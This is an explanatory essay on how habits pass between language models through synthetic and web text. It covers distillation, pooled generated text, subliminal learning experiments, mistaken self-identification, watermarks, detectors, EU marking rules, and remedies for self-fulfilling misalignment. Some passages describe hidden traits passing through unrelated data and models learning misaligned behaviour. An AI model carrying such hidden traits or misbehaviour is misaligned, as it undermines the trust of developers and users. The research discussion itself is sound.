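These models updated themselves after every passage, whereas developers release new models months apart and train them on far more varied text, so the figures don't show how successive releases will behave. But the same distinction applies to synthetic data that developers add on purpose. Much of the synthetic data for the largest *K2-Horizon* model came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights don't change. The new model may pick up that model's habits, but they can't grow if every later version uses the same source, though they could if each version wrote the data for the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured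 Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes that a model in a network of models can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable.

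## When models learn from other developers' models

The experiments on repeated training mostly follow a single line of models, but habits can also pass between different developers' models. K2-Horizon, for example, learned partly from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote much of its synthetic training data. Cross-model contamination is the unrecorded passage of one model's habits into another through training data. K2-Horizon is not really a case of it, because its team named GPT-OSS-120B as the source. Anyone who found one of that model's habits in K2-Horizon would know to check the synthetic data.

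### Three routes between developers

If a competitor's crawler collected the project manager's guide, the competitor's model could accidentally learn the assistant's reluctance to give estimates. The competitor would not have chosen the assistant as a source and probably wouldn't know which model wrote the answers. Because web text comes from many models, a model trained on it is more likely to learn habits that most assistants share than a habit peculiar to one of them, which would make up a much smaller part of the corpus.

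The competitor could also question the assistant on purpose and train on its answers, which is called distillation. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Orca, whose developers openly fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, that would be more than 16 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, describes the accusation as part of a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

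The remaining route is a shared synthetic dataset, where someone publishes a collection of the assistant's answers and several developers train on it. In *Less is Enough* (2026), for example, researchers had a Llama model write one dataset and used it to fine-tune models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all of which improved. Any habit in the Llama model's answers could also have spread to all three, making the Mistral and Qwen models more alike even though neither had trained on the other's output. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the prompts and the choice of model used to write a synthetic dataset affect the traits of a model trained on it.

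### A shared pool of generated text

Vu and colleagues modelled the web route. In their setup, developers repeatedly retrain on private data, shared public data and a pool of generated text. Each developer's model contributes the same amount of text to the pool.

Besides $\alpha$, the share of generated text, the mixture depends on a second weight, $\beta$, which is the private share of the remaining, real data:

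$$\underbrace{(1-\alpha)\beta}_{\text{private}} + \underbrace{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}_{\text{public}} + \underbrace{\alpha}_{\text{generated}} = 1$$

With both weights at 0.5, each model's training data is a quarter private, a quarter public and half generated. If there are three developers, two thirds of the generated text, or a third of all the training data, comes from competitors' models.

The team analysed this process mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Information from each developer's private data gradually reaches the other developers through the generated text. This can correct a bias that a developer could not correct with its own data. In simulations, small to moderate values of $\alpha$ made every developer's model more accurate, and the benefit was larger when more of the real data was private. But if developers train only on generated text, random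 error keeps growing from round to round.

The researchers then tried it with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. Each copy had a different private dataset, made up of science questions, school maths problems or school science questions. They used a collection of books as the public data. They ran 15 generations, with 12,500 training examples in each, at values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both weights.

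Without generated text, each model did worse on the others' tasks than the model trained on those tasks. In one case, the model that hadn't trained on the task had a loss (prediction error per token) of about 3, while the one that had trained on it had a loss of about 2. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about 7. When half the data was generated, the weaker model's loss fell to about 2 as well. It had therefore learned something missing from its own data, and the two models had become more alike on that task.

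This is good evidence that useful content can pass between models through generated text, but weaker evidence that habits can, because two models can have the same loss and still give different answers. The set-up also made transfer easy, because the models wrote their text in response to prompts from the private datasets. Vu and colleagues note that all the newly collected data was synthetic, which is a simplification because a real crawl also brings in new human text.

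### Wider models that are more alike

An example with invented numbers shows how contamination can make each model more varied while making different models more alike. Suppose that one developer's human data always answers "Name a tree" with oak and another's always says maple. Each trains half on its own human data and half on the pooled output of both models. The pool is always half oak and half maple, so the first model says oak with probability

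$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

and the second says oak with probability 0.25. The entropy of each model's answers rises from 0 to 0.81 bits, so neither is as narrow as before. But the chance that the two give the same answer rises from 0 to 37.5 percent.

The exchange can add variety only if the models start out different. If both developers' models already produced "oak" every time, the pool would contain only "oak". The *Artificial Hivemind* results suggest that real models often start out quite similar, so the exchange may add less variety for them than it does in this example.

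### When differences survive

Vu and colleagues put all the generated text into one pool, but real developers may take more from some models than from others. Wei and colleagues therefore represent the developers as a network. They measure the diversity of the network as the variance between models' average outputs. If the links are equally strong in both directions, every developer uses the same proportion of synthetic data and each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, then

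$$D_{\text{out}} \leq \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu)^2}$$

$D_{\text{data}}$ is the diversity of the developers' real data, $\lambda$ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and $\mu$ measures how well connected the network is. In the tree example, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 1, so a quarter of the original diversity remains. If each developer instead took 95 percent of its synthetic data from its own model and 5 percent from its competitor's, $\mu$ would be 0.1 and about 83 percent would remain.

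Models therefore stay most different when their developers have different human data, use little synthetic data and rarely use synthetic data from one another's models. Having different human data may be the hardest condition to meet. Vu and colleagues point out that public training datasets overlap a great deal, with GPT-3, Llama 1 and Phi-2 all using data from Common Crawl.

Wei and colleagues tested these predictions with four image generators. One had pictures from all ten categories of a standard dataset, and the others had only two or three each. More synthetic data and denser connections between models generally made their outputs more alike. Models trained in isolation kept producing different outputs, but mainly because they were unstable. High diversity between models can therefore be a sign of errors.

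A network also affects whether a habit grows. Wei and colleagues give each model an amplification factor for how strongly it exaggerates a disturbance that arrives through synthetic data. For every closed loop of models, they multiply together these factors and the shares of data passed along. They can guarantee that the network will settle only if the product for every loop is below 1.

The earlier toy model of growth shows why the other developers in a loop matter. Suppose a habit has a rate of 10 percent in unadjusted text. Developer A's post-training triples the habit and developer B's halves it. If A took 60 percent of its data from its own previous model, the habit would reach the ceiling, because $3 \times 0.6$ is more than 1. But if A and B each took that 60 percent from the other's model, the product around the loop would be

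$$3 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

and the habit would settle at about 34 percent in A's model and 12 percent in B's. Without any text from models, the rates would be 30 and 5 percent. So B's post-training prevents runaway growth in A's model, but B's own model ends up with more than twice as much of the habit.

### When human selection backfires

People usually publish the answers they like best. Earlier work on single models found that this selection gradually moves a model towards its users' preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this may not hold when two models learn from each other.

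Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people select one model's clearest picture captions for its next round of training. This directly raises clarity by 1 point but lowers detail by 1 point. A second model learns from the captions, and its output returns to the first model's training data, bringing back half of any loss of detail. The total loss of detail settles at 2 points, because $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. If each point of lost detail makes captions 0.8 points less clear, the overall change in clarity is

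$$1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$$

Selecting for clarity has made the captions less clear.

Zhang and colleagues give a worked example with a similar reversal, but with their numbers, repeated training would move the models away from the calculated stable point. Their simulation is more convincing. Giving one model more curated data helped the other when the two were weakly linked, but harmed it when the link was strong. The model given more curated data improved in both cases.

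The researchers prove that both models will settle if each keeps a large enough share of real data. More curation is then certain to help the curated model if the selected examples push it in a direction close enough to what its users want and the other model's feedback does not distort that push too much. Curation can also fail because the two models' users want different things. In one set-up, one group prefers warm colours and the other prefers cool ones, so examples that please one group can make the other group's model worse. These results concern how well models satisfy their users, and a model can become less satisfying without becoming narrower.

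### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A habit can usually pass between models only if it shows in the text, as the lack of estimates does in the assistant's sample answers. But Cloud and colleagues found that models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

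In one of their own tests, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. But the effect was fragile. The students had trained with a standard opening instruction telling them that they were Qwen, and without it the share was only 12.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the model. Even with LoRA, the effect appeared only at some sizes of the add-on.

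Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. The teacher's preference is a small change to those parameters, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those numbers can change its parameters in a similar way, so it acquires the preference too. In a differently built model, the change that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with animals. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that the teacher and student need the same starting parameters.

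Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that shared parameters help a great deal but are not necessary. They tested many pairs of small base models, mostly from the Pythia family. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than did every control student trained on numbers from a model with no special preference.

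| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
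| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred but was usually weak, and the large majority of runs failed and are excluded from the medians. A few runs showed much larger effects, including a 61-point rise in one pair that shared neither starting parameters nor data order. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all of a student's parameters, so it is not purely a product of LoRA. However, the models in these tests were tiny by current standards, and longer training on the numbers could strengthen the effect but weaken the student's general language ability.

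Part of the signal is how often the teacher used each number. The team replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. Within the same model, between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 percent in OLMo models. The order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must therefore matter more in OLMo.

More complex traits can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Another copy of the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, scoring 9.5 percent compared with 9.3 percent for a control.

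Ordinary prose may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects. Web text covers an even wider range, but it comes from many models, and none of these experiments tested such a mixture.

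Subliminal learning is therefore most plausible between successive versions of one developer's model, or between companies that build on the same openly released model. Between separately pretrained models, visible imitation is probably much more important. Even a weak hidden effect would matter for filtering, because deleting every example of a habit might not remove all traces of it. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they tested, such as favourite animals, simplistic. It is unclear whether a reluctance to give estimates would spread in the same way.

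### Models that give the wrong name

The most familiar evidence for contamination is that models' outputs sometimes name another company as their developer. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, describe Spark, a model by the Chinese company iFlytek. Its output appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and directed a user who asked for technical documentation to OpenAI's website. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said both models had learned from common public data, which included links to OpenAI.

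Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven gave a wrong identity. They then compared the models' answers to other questions. Versions of the same model tended to answer alike, but the seven models' answers differed from those of the models they had named. The researchers concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, and did not come from copying.

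Their test is good evidence that a company had not simply renamed another company's model, but much weaker evidence against contamination, because a model can learn from some of ChatGPT's answers and still differ from ChatGPT overall. Calling the error a "hallucination" also doesn't explain where the name came from. If Spark said "OpenAI" because its training data contained ChatGPT transcripts, the statement would be both a hallucination and a result of contamination.

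Getting its own name wrong is still poor evidence that a model was deliberately distilled from another. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. It would be surprising if Google had built Gemini by distilling Wenxin. More likely, Chinese text about chatbots often mentioned Wenxin, and Gemini learned the name from it.

Some invented numbers show how little a wrong name might tell an investigator. Suppose that 20 percent of developers have secretly distilled a competitor's model. Half of their models sometimes give the competitor's name, as do a quarter of everyone else's models. Among models that give the wrong name, the share that came from secret distillation is

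$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The correct name is also weak evidence of how a model was trained, because a developer that distils a competitor's model can replace the competitor's name throughout the data or train the new model to give the right one. iFlytek had already corrected the name Spark gave by the time Li and colleagues tested it.

A model's name may spread to another model even if it doesn't appear in the distilled text. If pretraining has taught a model that an assistant with a certain style is called Claude, fine-tuning it on answers in that style could lead it to call itself Claude. Its use of the name would be evidence about the style of its training data, but a person or another model that had picked up Claude's style could have written that data.

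### Other reasons for models to be alike

Competing models can become alike by training on the same human data, even if neither trained on the other's output. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune on a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. According to the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus both gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Both models could have learned this tendency from the same state-controlled media, so the similarity alone doesn't show that one learned it from the other.

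Similar preference training could also make models alike. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters favour familiar text. If this is true at every company, two developers could both end up with an assistant that says oak even if they shared no training data.

Human-written text about famous chatbots can also lead a model to misidentify itself or pick up some of those chatbots' habits. Thousands of articles describe ChatGPT as an AI assistant made by OpenAI, so a new assistant that has learned little about its own origins may say that OpenAI made it. Guides to how ChatGPT handles estimates could spread its behaviour in the same way. This would still be cross-model contamination, even though no model wrote the guides.

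Each explanation would tend to leave a somewhat different pattern, and testing it would require different records.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental intake from the web | Resemblance grows in base models with newer web data | Which model wrote each page, and when |
| Deliberate distillation | Close resemblance to one version of one model, especially on the tasks the developer asked it about | The fine-tuning data and its source |
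| Shared synthetic dataset | Several developers' models acquire the same habit at about the same time | Which datasets each developer used, and who or what wrote them |
| Common human data | Base models with only pre-ChatGPT data already share the habit | The contents of the older corpora |
| Similar preference training | The habit is weak in base models and appears in preference tuning | Copies of the model from each stage, and the raters' choices |
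| Text about famous chatbots | Models repeat well-known names and habits more than undocumented ones | Which pages mention the chatbot, and who wrote them |

The patterns often overlap. Newer web data contains more text by chatbots and more text about them, so a trend over time can't separate their effects. A shared dataset may also contain answers from a model whose narrowness came from its raters' preferences. A model trained on those answers would inherit the effect of those preferences even if its developer did no preference tuning.

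For example, "serendipity" is a favourite answer in *The One-Word Census*. The Olmo model seems to have acquired it during post-training, which makes shared human data a less likely explanation. But the answer could have come from fine-tuning examples written by another company's model or by people who like the word, or from a broader change in style that made it more probable. Olmo's makers publish their fine-tuning data, so a researcher could search for the word and check where those examples came from. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the data nor copies of the model from earlier stages of training. If the answer came from web pages with no recorded author, even the developer may be unable to trace it.

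## What provenance records and filtering could change

If web pages came with reliable provenance records, a developer could look up which model wrote the pages behind a habit such as favouring the word "serendipity". Before training, the developer could also leave out AI-written pages or give them less weight. Very little web text has such a record, so developers have to use cruder measures. Most of these do nothing about text written by people who have adjusted to AI.

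### What a useful record would hold

A useful record would have five fields. For the project manager's planning guide, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the guide | Where it usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The manager for the advice and prompts, an AI assistant for the answers | Copying, when another site reposts the guide without the byline |
| Date | March for the answers, June for the guide | Crawling, because many pages have no date that software can read |
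| Model and version | The assistant's name and exact version | Writing, because the manager copies only the words of each answer |
| Degree of editing | Two answers shortened, the rest unchanged | Publishing, because only the final version goes online |
| Source of synthetic data | The prompt and settings behind each answer | Copying, when someone adds the answers to a dataset without documenting them |

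An AI assistant's provider knows which version of the assistant wrote each answer and when, but this information isn't copied when someone pastes the answer into a web page. Image files can carry it as metadata. The European Commission (2026) accepts in its code of practice on marking AI-generated content that free-form text can't carry such metadata.

Crawlers add one dependable field, the date they captured a page, so a page from a 2021 crawl can't contain an answer by ChatGPT. But text-extraction software may discard the byline along with the menus, and deduplication may keep a reposted copy instead of the original.

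Even a complete record would leave out the most important fact about adjusted human text, which is that AI influenced it. The record would correctly list the manager's advice as human writing, but it wouldn't show that the manager had given up on single estimates because of an assistant. A sixth field could list the AI tools an author uses, but authors often don't know how a tool has affected them, as the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues showed.

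### Six measures and the two channels

| Measure | Effect on AI-written text | Effect on adjusted human text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date before ChatGPT | Excludes nearly all of it | Excludes nearly all of it | Excludes everything else written since |
| Detector | Removes much of it | Almost none | Misses edited text and discards some human pages |
| Watermark | Identifies marked text that nobody has heavily edited | None | Covers only new text from providers that use one |
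| Publisher label | Identifies what publishers disclose | None, unless they also label guides | Disappears easily in copying and extraction |
| Marker string asking for exclusion | Removes pages whose owners add it | The same | Depends on developers searching for it |
| Developer's log of synthetic data | Covers what the developer added on purpose | None | Gives no information about web pages |

A cut-off date is the only one of the six that reliably excludes both kinds of text. The developer only needs to know that a crawler had captured a page by November 2022, not when someone wrote it. But the training data would contain nothing about later events, software or research, which is a severe drawback. A compromise would be to give older pages extra weight on subjects that change slowly. For example, advice on estimating how long a project will take has probably not changed much since 2022,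 unlike advice on database software.

Watermarks hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. About 100 of the 200 tokens in an unmarked passage would come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.1$$

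Suppose the watermark raises the count to 130, which is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. If an editor then replaces half the tokens, the expected count falls to 115, or 2.1 standard deviations above chance. About 2 percent of unmarked passages would score that high, so a developer searching billions of pages could not catch the edited passage without also discarding a lot of human text. Predictable answers are also harder to mark because the model has fewer words to choose between, so a watermark may work worst on the narrowest text.

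A marker string is a unique sequence of characters that a page's owner adds to ask developers not to train on the page. People who write tests for AI models use them to keep the answers out of training data. The manager could put one in the guide to cover both the advice and the assistant's answers. But few people who publish prompting guides want AI systems to ignore them, and a copied extract would probably leave the string out. If a finished model can reproduce the string, its developer probably failed to filter out some pages that contained it.

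A developer's own log is the easiest record to keep. It could list the model, version, prompt, sampling settings and random seed used for each synthetic document. With such a log, the K2 team could trace "Good luck!" to the model and prompt that produced it, and the researchers whose programs reused random numbers could have found the fault by checking the seeds.

Providers can also log what their assistants write for users, then search a web crawl for matches. A provider could find its own assistant's answers this way, but not a competitor's. It would have to keep a great deal of its users' text, and the European Commission expects companies that sign its code to limit how long they keep such logs. The Commission also doesn't accept logging alone as a way of marking output.

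### A detector example

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000,000 pages, 35 percent of them written by models. Its detector catches 90 percent of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human-written ones.

| | Collected | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written pages | 350,000 | 315,000 | 35,000 |
| Human pages | 650,000 | 13,000 | 637,000 |

The AI-written share of what remains is

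$$\frac{35{,}000}{35{,}000 + 637{,}000} \approx 5.2\%$$

This is a large improvement on 35 percent, though the filter also removes 13,000 human pages. The detector does not target human text that reflects an adjustment to AI. If a fifth of the human pages are of this kind, there are 130,000 of them before filtering and about 127,400 afterwards. Their share of the corpus rises from 13 to 19 percent because the filter removes so much other text.

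The toy model of growth, with the same fixed multiplier as before, illustrates the possible effect on a habit that has a rate of 10 percent in unadjusted text. The detector would reduce the share of the corpus that reflects the released model from 48 to 24 percent, and the habit would settle at 11.9 percent of the corpus instead of 18.6 percent. A perfect detector would lower this only to 11.4 percent, because all the adjusted human text would remain. Better detectors would help more if adjusted human text were rarer.

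Real detectors may also do worse than this one. For English text, Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of 72 percent on AI-written pages and a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent on older pages. At those rates, 98,000 AI-written pages would remain, making up 13.6 percent of the filtered corpus, and the developer would discard 29,250 human pages.

The detector's errors would also follow a pattern. It is more likely to miss AI-written pages that somebody edited, and it may discard the human-written pages that sound most like an assistant. A detector could therefore remove a model's style from a corpus while leaving many of its ideas. Giving flagged pages less weight, instead of deleting them, would reduce the damage from false alarms but let more AI-written text through.

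### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to the text their systems generate and to make that text detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), this and related duties apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking output, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

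Text from before August 2, when the duty began, will mostly stay unmarked because nobody has to label it retrospectively, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Later crawls will keep collecting this text.

The duty also covers much less than a provenance record would. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that providers don't have to keep a history of where content came from and how it changed. The mark should show that a machine produced the content, and providers should not process information about the person who created it. This protects users' privacy, but authors would have to fill in the author field themselves.

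Providers don't have to mark several kinds of text that matter for training, namely source code (including comments that form an integral part of it), translations and grammar corrections. They do have to mark summaries, and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. It is less clear how the code exemption applies to the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, which are mostly plain English in a simple markup format. If an agent drafts such a file, a later developer may find no mark on it.

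The code of practice explains how providers can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The Commission acknowledges that watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts, and some of the assistant's answers in the manager's guide would probably be too short. The code also encourages companies to record the system's name, the provider and the time, and lets them add the model's version. These details belong in metadata, which the pasted answers can't hold.

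A developer filtering a corpus also needs access to every provider's detection tool. Signatories can restrict detection of watermarks in text to verified experts, and a crawl has billions of pages to check. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reports that signatories must make their detection systems work together by February 2, 2027. They could do this through a shared standard or a public signal that shows which company's detector to use. Such a signal would give a developer at least the provider's name, which would help trace a habit from one company's models to another's.

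The Act separately requires organisations to label some of the AI-generated text they publish. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* limits the requirement to text that informs the public on matters of public interest and has had no human review or editorial control. The manager chose and arranged the assistant's answers, so the guide almost certainly wouldn't need a label.

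The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to Compliance Hub (2026), the rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The official template, from July 2025, has entries for the main websites a developer crawled and for the models that wrote its synthetic data. A completed summary could therefore reveal a case like K2-Horizon's use of GPT-OSS-120B even if the developer had not announced it, but it can't identify AI-written pages that a crawler collected by accident.

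California's Assembly Bill 2013, as enacted in 2024, requires a similar summary from January 1, 2026. Developers must describe the sources of their datasets, say when they collected the data, and disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. Neither law requires anyone to identify human text that reflects an adjustment to AI.

### Remedies that need no record of origin

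Some remedies depend on what a text contains, not on who wrote it. Turner proposed several in his TurnTrout post on self-fulfilling misalignment, and developers could adapt most of them to models' ordinary habits.

One option is to filter text by subject, which lowered misaligned choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Unlike a detector, this filter could remove the manager's advice, because a guide to planning with AI mentions AI. It would not remove a human-written plan that copied the three-scenario format without mentioning where the format came from. The filter in the experiment also removed a lot of text, including 7.9 percent of the midtraining data.

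Critics of filtering by subject argue that a model needs training text about how AI systems fail if it is to help with safety research or advise governments. A model could learn to misbehave during reinforcement learning even if its training text never described misbehaviour, and it might then be less able to correct itself. For ordinary habits, filtering by subject would also remove guides that show an assistant giving a single estimate, along with those that show it avoiding one.

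Turner's second proposal is to add or repeat documents that show good behaviour. Tice and colleagues found this more effective than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Adding them lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Adding them only near the end of training still gave most of the benefit, so a developer could use this method on a base model it already has. Training each of the study's models from scratch took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are high-end AI chips.

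To counter narrowing, the added examples would need to be varied as well as good. Some answers to planning questions could give a single figure, while others could give a range, a set of scenarios, or a short explanation of why an estimate isn't possible yet. A few examples might not be enough, as Fortier and colleagues found with their sandwich metaphor. OpenAI's results also suggest that such documents may change little beyond the situations they describe. If so, a developer would need separate examples for each habit.

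Adding synthetic text to teach a model good behaviour could also teach it the writing habits of the models that produced the text. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six models to write roughly 15 million synthetic documents. Examples written by people, or dating from before 2022, would avoid most of this problem but cost more to collect.

Turner also suggested tagging text during training, a method called conditional pretraining. The developer puts one tag before documents that show the behaviour it wants and another before documents that don't. The model learns from both, so it keeps the knowledge that a filter would remove, and the developer later prompts it with the first tag. But the developer still needs a way to sort the documents, and the unwanted behaviour remains in the model, where a prompt that resembles the second tag might bring it out. If the tags were based on dates, a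 model prompted to write like pages from before ChatGPT might give more varied answers, but it might also answer as though it were still 2022.

Gradient routing confines what the model learns from chosen documents to one part of its parameters, which the developer can then remove. This might delete a habit more thoroughly than filtering, because documents that the developer failed to label may also affect mainly that part. However, it requires changes to the training software, and removing the habit could also remove useful knowledge learned from the same documents.

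A related idea is to give the assistant a name or symbol that has no history in the training data, so that the model doesn't predict that the assistant will behave like the AI systems described there. One objection is that a sharply defined good character might make it easier for a model to produce the opposite character. The name will also acquire a history once the assistant is public, because people will write about the assistant under that name and the next generation of models will be trained on what they write.

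Turner wanted researchers to test these ideas in three stages: build a dataset to measure existing models, compare remedies on small models, and then have an AI company try the best ones at scale. Tice and colleagues did much of the second stage for two remedies, filtering and adding documents. They studied misalignment, and nobody has yet made the same comparison for variety of behaviour.

Companies that keep updating one model could also start each new version from the original model, which mostly prevented growth in the preference-tuning experiments by Roe and colleagues.

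### Measuring variety at each release

A developer can correct a habit only after noticing it. Before each release, the developer could ask the old and new models the same questions many times and compare the range of answers. Parikh's one-word questions would suit part of such a test because their answers are easy to count. The developer could also check for the missing estimates by asking planning questions and counting how many replies give a figure.

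The test needs enough answers to detect a small change. Suppose, as an illustration, that 10 percent of the old model's replies avoid giving a figure and 15 percent of the new model's do. With 100 independent replies from each model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 5-point rise. With 1,000 replies from each, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The replies should come from many different questions, since a thousand answers about one database would show little about planning in general.

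The choice of questions matters even more than their number. A set drawn from recent conversations with users would leave out requests that earlier models had discouraged. Old forums, handbooks and workplace manuals would be a better source, because people wrote them before they had an AI assistant to adjust to.

A comparison with the previous release shows only whether a model has become narrower since then, so the test should also include human answers. Newly collected answers may be written by language models, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. Answers from before 2022 avoid this problem, but some will be out of date.

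More variety isn't always an improvement. A model that gave five different answers to the question about the divisors of 196 would score well on entropy, but at least four of the answers would be wrong. The test therefore has to check quality too, and treat questions with one correct answer separately. Developers might also tune a model to the test, for example by teaching it to name more trees, without making it more varied elsewhere. Keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder.

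The test takes little compute compared with training, since it mostly requires running finished models. Outsiders can do much of it, as Parikh did with 105 models, but they usually can't test a commercial base model. A developer can run the same questions on the base model and again after each stage of post-training. This would show at which stage the estimates disappeared, but finding the pages or the earlier model responsible would still require a record of where the training text came from.
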